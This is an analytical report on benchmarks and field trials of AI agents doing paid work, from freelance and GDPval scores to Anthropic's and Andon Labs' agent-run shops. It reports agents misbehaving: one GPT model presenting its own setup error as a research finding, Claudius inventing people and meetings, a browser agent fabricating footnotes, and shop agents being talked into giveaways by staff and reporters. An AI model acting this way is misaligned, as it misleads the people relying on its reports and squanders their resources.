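Claude Fable 5's score was first published as 16.1% and later corrected to 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that the testers could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The first score corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6% (35/240), and if it had completed them all, 23.8% (57/240). The corrected score corresponds to 38 successes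 out of 240, so the model completed three of the missing 22 if the first 35 verdicts stood. Its score was still the highest on the leaderboard when Yanakiev (2026) read it on September 7.

Newer models don't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, below several older systems. In the November results, the leader completed nearly twice as many projects as the runner-up, and the other four models in the top five scored between 17% and 21%. A client who picked one of those four would have seen a much smaller improvement since the summer than the top score suggests.

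The Center for AI Safety estimates that the best score doubles every three months. That fits the announcement dates: the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, almost exactly four doublings, in about twelve and a half months. But Manus had produced most of its launch deliverables in June 2025, and counted from then, each doubling took a little over four months. Some of the gain also came from better scaffolds and larger budgets, which the testers introduced in 2026. And the score can't go above 100%, as Welingelichte Kringen points out, so it can double only once more from 41.3%.

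### Why the dollar figure is lower

Besides the automation rate, Mazeika and colleagues report "dollars earned", the total original price of the projects that an agent completes. As with SWE-Lancer, no one actually pays the agent. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* gave $1,810, but the paper and Scale AI's announcement give $1,720.

Manus earned 1.2% of the total money and completed 2.5% of the projects. The automation rate counts a $50 job and a $5,000 job equally, whereas the dollar figure counts each completed job at its price. The six projects Manus completed had an average price of about $290, compared with $633 for the whole set. The most expensive project cost $22,500, nearly 16% of the total. An agent that completed only that project would have an automation rate of 0.4% but would earn thirteen times as much as Manus.

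The dollar figure can also change the ranking. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same automation rate at launch, but Sonnet earned $1,280 and Grok only $858. GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok but earned $1,180. With so few successes, such differences come from one or two well-paid jobs, so the automation rate is the steadier measure. The dollar figure is still useful for showing that the early successes were mostly in low-paid work.

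The Center for AI Safety found that the newer models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. The models still failed at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. Because price and working time are closely correlated in this set, the newer models' share of the money may be closer to their share of the projects than it was for Manus.

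The researchers also estimate how much a buyer would save, a measure they call "autoflation". They take the cheapest acceptable version of each project, whether an AI or a person made it, and compare the total with the cost of using people for everything:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest acceptable version ÷ total cost using people only)

When every AI fails a project, the cheapest acceptable version is the human one, so the saving is zero. The calculation therefore treats failed attempts as free and leaves out the cost of checking, while the expected-value formula includes both costs.

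The published figures allow a rough estimate of what this would have cost at launch. The average attempt cost $2.34 in inference, so 240 attempts cost about $560, which leaves about $1,160 of Manus's $1,720. One judge would need about 46 hours to look at all 240 deliverables once, so an owner who paid a checker more than $25 an hour would have lost money. With three judges per project, as in the experiment, the limit falls to about $8.50 an hour. The estimate is optimistic because the judges could compare each deliverable with a finished professional version, which a real owner would not have.

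Inference became a larger expense in 2026, when the testers allowed up to $150 of it per project for Fable 5. If the projects it completed successfully paid the average price of $633, its 15.8% success rate would bring in about $100 per attempt. An attempt that used the full $150 would lose about $50 on average, before the cost of checking the work, though the testers set the limit so that most attempts would stay below it. At Fable 5.2's success rate, an attempt would bring in about $261, leaving $111 for checking and profit if it also cost $150.

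### What goes wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations at launch. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. The figures total more than 100% because one deliverable can have several faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one picture to the next, and a web game worked but had graphics far below a professional standard.

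A person would have caught many of these faults by opening the file before sending it. The researchers attribute many failures to the agents' inability to check and correct their finished work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result or using it. The Center for AI Safety later found that agents tend to overrate their own work, and that results improved when a second agent critiqued it.

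The early successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, advertisements, reports and interactive charts. Scale AI concluded that agents do well when they create something from scratch and badly when they have to edit existing material or follow precise instructions. The ring fits this description, but agents also separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and combined voice-overs with intro and outro music, which are both editing jobs. Whether a suitable tool exists may explain the results better. A program that separates vocals does nearly the whole job in one step, whereas no single tool turns a scanned floor plan into a set of consistent drawings. Projects with many files that have to match were still the hardest in November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen, and programming jobs also still failed often.

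### An AI judge in place of people

Human judging is slow and expensive, and it gets slower as the work improves. An eight-second video can be rejected quickly, but a ring with slightly wrong prongs has to be examined closely. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an AI agent to do the judging. It opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client might, and decided whether the AI's work was acceptable.

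The testers calibrated the automated judge on four earlier systems, adjusting its acceptance threshold until it gave about the same combined automation rate as human judges, 3.3%. They then applied it, unchanged, to two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables (about 43 projects), where people had accepted 6.25% (15 projects), and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had accepted 8.33%.

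The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so the testers consider it useful for tracking relative progress. But it put GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 less than one percentage point apart, while people had found a difference of two points. An owner deciding whether to send a deliverable to a client also needs to know whether that deliverable is acceptable, not just which model ranks higher. If the owner had relied on this judge, most of the GPT-5.5 work sent to clients would have been work that people reject.

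The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging these projects requires the same skills as doing them. To discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at its shape, and agents are still bad at operating such programs. The calibration probably made matters worse. Four systems with a combined rate of 3.3% provided only about 32 acceptable deliverables to learn from, and many of the unacceptable ones had crude faults. A threshold that separates good videos from empty files may not exclude a plausible video with the wrong content. To keep such a judge accurate, testers would have to recalibrate it whenever models improved, using the human verdicts whose expense it was meant to avoid.

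## Expert-written tasks and an employer's own work

The Remote Labor Index leans toward video, 3D modeling and design, so it is of limited use for judging whether an agent can draft a contract or reconcile accounts. Testers who want to cover more office work can pay professionals to write tasks, or they can take tasks from their own work.

### How GDPval works

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* introduced GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), in September 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose from each the occupations with the highest total pay that people do mainly on a computer. An occupation met the computer requirement if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. Up to 40% of an occupation's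 work can therefore be physical, and GDPval doesn't test that work. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. They based each task on something they had produced at work. Other experts reviewed each task about five times before it went into the set.

OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and the launch scores come from these. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders from the relevant occupation judged each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Removing the labels from the deliverables didn't fully hide whose they were, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

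### What the win-or-tie rate rewards

When Patwardhan and colleagues launched their test, Claude Opus 4.1 led with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and by February 2026 the best published rate was 74%, for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro.

A model that equals a professional would have a win-or-tie rate above 50%, because ties count in the model's favor. Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro won outright 60% of the time, which leaves about 14% ties and 26% losses. Two equally good workers who tied that often would each have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro's rate was about 74%, whereas a model at 52% with the same share of ties would lose more often than it won.

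The rate also varies with the deliverable's file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint presentations and only 14% on plain text, while GPT-5 won 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that text-only tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the format may not be the whole cause. They also found that Claude, which had the higher overall score, was strongest on layout and other visual qualities, while GPT-5 was strongest on following instructions and calculating correctly. A company that sends slides to clients may reasonably care about layout, but one that relies on the figures in a spreadsheet would probably have been better off with GPT-5.

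Some of the early losses were easy to avoid. More than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers then wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work and look at each page as an image. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its deliverable in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared and the win rate rose by five percentage points, although 64% of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors. So the original score was low partly because the prompt hadn't drawn out what GPT-5 could do. But an employer who gave GPT-5 the task without such a prompt would have gotten the same black squares and had to work out how to remove them.

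The 71% agreement between GDPval's graders also limits how high a model can score. Suppose, for simplicity, that each comparison has only two possible verdicts, that one of them is right, and that graders make mistakes independently. Each grader would then be right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92% of the time. A model whose work was better on every task would still score only about 82%, because graders would wrongly prefer the person's work in the rest. Averaging over nearly 2,000 comparisons removes much of the random noise from the score, but not this limit. In practice, graders probably make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is far better, so a very strong model could score higher. Even so, a score well below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that professionals still do some of the tasks better.

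OpenAI also trained a model to grade in the experts' style. It agrees with human graders 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agree with one another. But OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them and doesn't provide automated results for all 220 tasks.

One way around the ceiling is to compare models with each other. The company Artificial Analysis does this on the same 220 tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, and uses the professionals' work only to anchor the rating scale. This method can still distinguish two models after both have overtaken the professionals, but it is weaker evidence of whether an employer could use their work. The test is separate from the similarly named GDPval v2, OpenAI's own follow-up.

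### What a complete brief leaves out

GDPval supplies complete instructions and all the necessary files, up to 38 per task, whereas employees often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, performance fell. They also excluded tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, communication with other people or extensive knowledge that nobody has written down. These exclusions make the tasks easier to share and grade, but they leave out things that take up much of a new employee's first few months.

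Even a complete brief may not list everything a good answer should cover. In a case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether it would be better for her taxes to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and she waited for a better offer, she could lose the tax break. A grader who checked only whether the agent had answered her question would pass the response, but an accountant would expect a warning about the deadline.

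The test consists of 50 such situations with 1,789 files, some of which contradict each other. Surge AI sells training data to AI companies, so it has a commercial reason to publish tests that expose gaps in their models, but conflicting files are also a common problem in real work, such as preparing a tax return.

APEX-Agents includes irrelevant files in its tasks, so an agent asked about a merger has to work out which of many documents matter. It can fail by relying on the wrong one even if its reasoning is otherwise sound. Mercor's grading method can catch this mistake because a memo based on the wrong contract will lack the facts on the grader's list, though it might look as professional as a correct one in a side-by-side comparison. However, a grader using the list can't give credit for a useful point that the list's writer didn't think of.

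Scores on such tests also apply only to a product as it was on a particular date. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* describes Anthropic's re-release of Claude Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity filter. The filter sent the requests it blocked, including some harmless coding work, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On APEX-SWE, Mercor's software test, Fable 5 scored 54.8%, about ten points lower than in June, while its results on professional services hardly changed. A software company that had chosen Fable 5 for its June score would have been getting some of its work from Opus 4.8 instead.

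The hardest of these tests is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. It gives agents long tasks in simulated workplaces, and the best model scored 12%. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject GDPval's method of sampling work by its share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models bring high returns. Their 11 domains include chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance.

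This is a sensible choice for an investor who wants to know where AI companies will earn money next. It is less useful for judging how much of today's paid work agents can do, because it relies on a forecast instead of the existing mix of work. The 12% also can't be compared with GDPval's 74% to show how much harder real work is. GDPval's rate is relative to a professional's work, so a model can score well on a task that both did badly. To interpret the 12%, an employer would need to know how professionals score under the same conditions, since it would be poor if they scored 90% but fairly respectable if they scored 20%.

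### Three tasks from a researcher's job

An employer can try an agent on its own work, so it doesn't need a representative sample of the economy. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested agents on its own work several times. The first attempt, in February 2026, was small and informal. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho argues that benchmarks favor clean, self-contained tasks because testers need to run them quickly and often. GDPval was slow to grade, but its tasks are self-contained. Ho points out that models matched the experts on GDPval while AI's effect on the economy remained muted.

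Ho picked three tasks that he or his colleagues had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI to do each. He judged each result by whether he would use it.

The first was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, which has more than forty adjustable parameters. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had the academic paper, the original website and a description of the graphs. It quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's, and some features were missing, including one for comparing scenarios. Ho could see that the numbers were wrong because he could compare them with the original, but someone who had ordered a new website from the paper alone might not have noticed.

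For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, using a topic and data that Ho supplied. The draft had no graphs or links, left out some of the survey questions and explained the forecasters' mistakes with claims that had no visible support. Ho gave it two rounds of feedback with about forty comments. This fixed some problems but created others, and he thought it would be easier to start from scratch. In the expected-value formula, this result counts as a high checking cost with no accepted work.

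The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and the newsletter platform Substack, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the whole text at once and eventually began reading it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text to Substack but left out some footnotes and made up the others. At one point the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The article wasn't sent, but Ho had been watching closely enough to step in, and supervising the agent that closely saved little time.

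| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

These are Ho's own forecasts, and their order differs from how hard the tasks are for a person. He finds writing an article much easier than building the website, but he expected AI to take longer to learn to write articles, partly because it is hard to measure whether writing has improved.

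The experiment is limited because Ho chose tasks that he expected to be difficult, knew that an AI had done the work, and made only a modest effort to get the best work out of it. But his employer would have published whatever he accepted, which gave him a reason to judge carefully that GDPval's graders didn't have.

### An employee's standard

By October, Epoch had turned this idea into a more systematic test, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

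Epoch graded the results by hand against a rubric, a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means the AI could take over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's own index, which combines results from many benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

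An average of 82% with no completed task is to be expected when each task has many requirements. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and an agent has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 on only about 2% of tasks. At 95% per item, it would complete 36% of tasks, and at 99%, it would complete 82%. Real requirements are not independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several at once. Still, the example suggests that an employer could see almost no usable work for a long time and then quite a lot after a small improvement.

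Hong and colleagues found that the October models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An employee who trusted the report would have been worse off than with no report. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but crammed so much information into a chart that it was hard to read.

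The November models had similar trouble with research. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so telling an agent to keep revising until it judges the work good enough is less likely to solve the problem.

A separate experiment, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found some of the same habits in two longer runs. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals on the first day. When their own reviews of the work raised serious problems, they mostly added caveats to the existing findings instead of trying another approach. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget unspent, so a shortage of time or money doesn't explain these failures.

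The one exception to the poor results at Epoch was the analysis of a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, though not that of an employee. This may be the most interesting result for a study of paid work, because people pay contractors too. However, a rubric score doesn't include the cost of checking and correcting the analysis.

The finding that no model completed any task also needs careful interpretation. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the remaining tasks, however much work the organization has already handed over. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, which is stricter than normal office practice.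 Ho said his own articles benefit from many comments by colleagues, and presumably few of his first drafts would meet every item on a checklist.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a more forgiving count of successes on the company's own research work. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so these may suit agents better than the researchers' typical work does, whereas Ho looked for difficult tasks.

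OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Nobody had to make the trade, so the answers are weak evidence of the agents' exact value. But they suggest that an agent can be very valuable to an employer even if it fails more than half of the longer tasks, as long as the people using it can tell which ones it fails.

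### A randomized trial of AI job interviews

Epoch tested whether the employer would accept an agent's work, but not what would change if it did. To measure that, researchers need to compare what happens with and without the agent. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel made this comparison in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines, and randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

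The AI only conducted the interviews. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interview, looked at the applicant's standardized test result and decided whether to make an offer.

Compared with human-led interviews, AI-led interviews resulted in 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Interview transcripts suggest that the AI did better because its interviews drew out more of the information that matters for hiring.

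The retention figure counts all applicants, including those who never got an offer. It rose by nearly the same proportion as the number who started work, so someone hired after an AI interview was about as likely to stay for a month as someone hired after a human one. If recruiters had made the additional offers by becoming less selective, more of the new hires would probably have been badly suited to the work and left. However, a month is a short time, and retention doesn't measure how well people do the job.

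The applicants who could choose their interviewer show why random assignment matters. Of these, 78% picked the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to do so. If the company had let everyone choose, the AI would have interviewed more of the weaker applicants, and it might have looked like a worse interviewer even if it was a better one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in test scores, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. A difference too large to be due to chance must then come from the interviewer.

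The other tests in this section can't separate causes in this way. GDPval's graders can prefer an agent's report without knowing whether it would have led to a better decision than the person's. The trial measured results that the company cared about, and those results reflected how people adapted to the AI. For example, recruiters gave AI-led interviews higher scores but relied more on the standardized test when deciding whom to hire. A side-by-side comparison of two transcripts would not have shown this. The trial therefore measured the effect of an AI interviewer combined with a human decision-maker, and it offers no evidence about what would happen if the AI also made the hiring decisions.

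Trials of this kind need many similar cases. A recruitment company holds thousands of interviews for much the same job, so it can distinguish a 12% difference in offers from chance. Epoch builds a website like GATE's only occasionally. Even if it randomly assigned every such project to an agent or an employee, it would need many years to detect a difference of that size.

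## Agents put in charge of shops

In the Philippine trial, an AI handled one step of hiring and people made the decisions. An agent running a shop decides for itself what to buy, what to charge and which customers' requests to grant, and a bad purchase can leave it with unsold stock weeks later. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began testing whether a model could run a shop, using a refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

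### The first phase of Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop for the company's employees for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

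People did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. The customers and their payments were real, but the bargaining with suppliers was partly staged.

Under its instructions, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published version of the instructions leaves the starting balance blank. The shop lost money over the month, and its net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, which it was then going to sell for less than it had paid.

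One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 even after a customer pointed out that employees could take one for free from a refrigerator next to the shop. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

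Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free items, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, a discount that requires a markup of a third just to recover the cost of the goods. When an employee pointed out that about 99% of its customers worked at Anthropic, Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

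On March 31, 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was April 1 and inventing a meeting at which security had explained everything as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, but the set-up had misled the agent in some ways, for example by presenting Slack messages as email.

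Claudius did some things well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, took a customer's suggestion to sell special items by pre-order, and refused requests for harmful substances. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of its failures.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had sold more than $14,000 of goods through its seven vending machines, using six models. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then paid the $1,000 out of that same credit, which left him with almost $49,000 of credit without spending any money. The agent also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. When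 someone asked whether the promotion was affordable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40, and it eventually canceled the orders.

At each site, people tried to fool the agent several times a day. Andon Labs welcomed this as free safety testing but acknowledged that it made the trials less realistic. In an ordinary office, a few people would do this, but most would just want a snack.

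### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a more successful shop. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a browser for checking prices. It could also send payment links, so customers could pay before it ordered anything. It still had to make purchases through a person.

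Claudius also got two AI colleagues. Clothius designed T-shirts and other merchandise, while Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, set sales targets and decided requests for special treatment. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes to be a simple procedure that made Claudius check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic also credits better instructions, which reduced the unwise discounts, and Clothius, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks.

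The chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, was probably less useful. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and a refund costs the shop the full price while a discount costs only part of it. Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times that number. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. On some nights the two agents messaged each other about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

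It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up and had no unchanged shop for comparison. The employees who shopped there also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Some of the improvement was outside the agent's control, because engraved tungsten cubes became much easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser engraver.

The agents still believed customers too readily. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a vote on the chief executive's name, someone claimed without evidence that his whole part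 of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by an employee called Mihir. Claudius believed the claim and announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive.

After Anthropic's staff lost interest in such tricks, the company let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent there started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says the reporters systematically talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

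The trial is good evidence that the agent couldn't withstand determined manipulation, a problem ordinary vending machines don't have because customers can't negotiate with them. It is weak evidence of how the agent would do with customers who wanted to buy something. But a shop on the open internet would also attract people who profit from manipulating the agent, and they would have a stronger motive than the reporters.

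### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. The founders chose the premises and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They gave an agent, Luna, $100,000, and it made most of the other decisions. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna picked the merchandise, hired contractors to fit out the shop, and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off. Fortune (2026) reports that the workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay.

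Accounts of the shop's losses disagree. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, put the loss at $62,000 after four months. A month later, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that just over $60,000 of the budget was left, which means a loss of about $40,000. Perhaps only the larger figure includes the cost of running the model, for which Andon Labs had paid Anthropic about $20,000 by then. That would explain most of the difference. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken a balance of $62,000 for a loss.

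Rent for four months came to $30,000, about half of the larger figure. The founders chose the premises, so it would be unfair to blame Luna for the rent. But the shop would have lost money even without it. According to Observer, Luna had estimated running costs of about $14,300 a month, or $6,800 without rent. Sales over five months were about $20,000, or $4,000 a month. That makes the rent-free loss about $2,800 a month, or $6,800 if the owner also had to pay for the model. The loss would be larger if Luna's estimate left out the cost of the goods.

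The shop's main problem was low sales. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, but it averaged around $130. The location doesn't seem to explain this. A reporter from the local news site SFGate, whom Slashdot quotes, considered it a good one for foot traffic but found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon. He compared the stock to a jumble of Christmas gag gifts. Although a human clerk stood at the counter, the reporter had to pick up a telephone to order a soda from Luna, which thought he wanted a lollipop.

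Luna was responsible for stock and prices. In the first weeks it spent about $15,000 on inventory and sold $2,000 worth, according to Good Morning America. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25, and an employee said that many other products came from Amazon, where customers could have ordered them themselves. Backlund told Good Morning America that Luna could do each task but might lack some strategic ability needed to make a profit.

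The press paid more attention to Luna's leniency as a boss. It approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop with no staff and it had to close. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Andon Labs had to prompt it to search its memory for the policy before it recommended dismissal. In July, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

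With sales of $130 a day, however, none of this can have cost the shop much. Opening 91 minutes late would lose about $25 in sales if the shop was normally open for eight hours, and closing for a whole day would lose $130. The same habits would be expensive in a busy shop, but here they account for a small part of the loss.

The employees also did some of the managing. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asked a human "Board" when it got stuck. But Felix Carson, a clerk, told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because doing so would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that was really an electrical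 cover. He still called Luna a decent manager because it was flexible about days off.

A human manager might also have lost money at this location, since new shops often do in their first months. To find out how much of the loss Luna caused, Andon Labs would need to compare the shop with a similar one that had a human manager and the same rent.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with two baristas and an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona set up the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and negotiated with suppliers. It works in cycles of about 30 minutes and is dormant between them, so it is usually inactive when a customer comes in, according to Business Today (2026).

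In its first two weeks, the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,660, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). More than a quarter of this came from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Publicity may have attracted both buyers, and the café still had to make the coffees. Without these deals, sales averaged about $240 a day.

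Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of this was the normal cost of opening. PYMNTS mentions a $13,000 deposit, which would account for most of the spending if it came out of the same budget. But Mona also wasted money. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. A barista had to come in on his day off for one that arrived at 5 a.m.

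Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fit in the text the model could process at one time. This would explain repeated orders, such as the ten it placed with one supplier within 48 hours, but not the eggs, which were a bad purchase even the first time.

The café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days and that running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. Even at $10 per purchase, sales on most days would have been under $100, well below those of the first two weeks.

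The location is partly to blame, since Business Today describes the café as hard to find, and the novelty had probably worn off. But Mona also drove customers away when it stopped ordering pastries and all other fresh food that summer, after noticing that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that by November, when Mona was running on a newer OpenAI model, the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball, and people who came in for lunch walked out.

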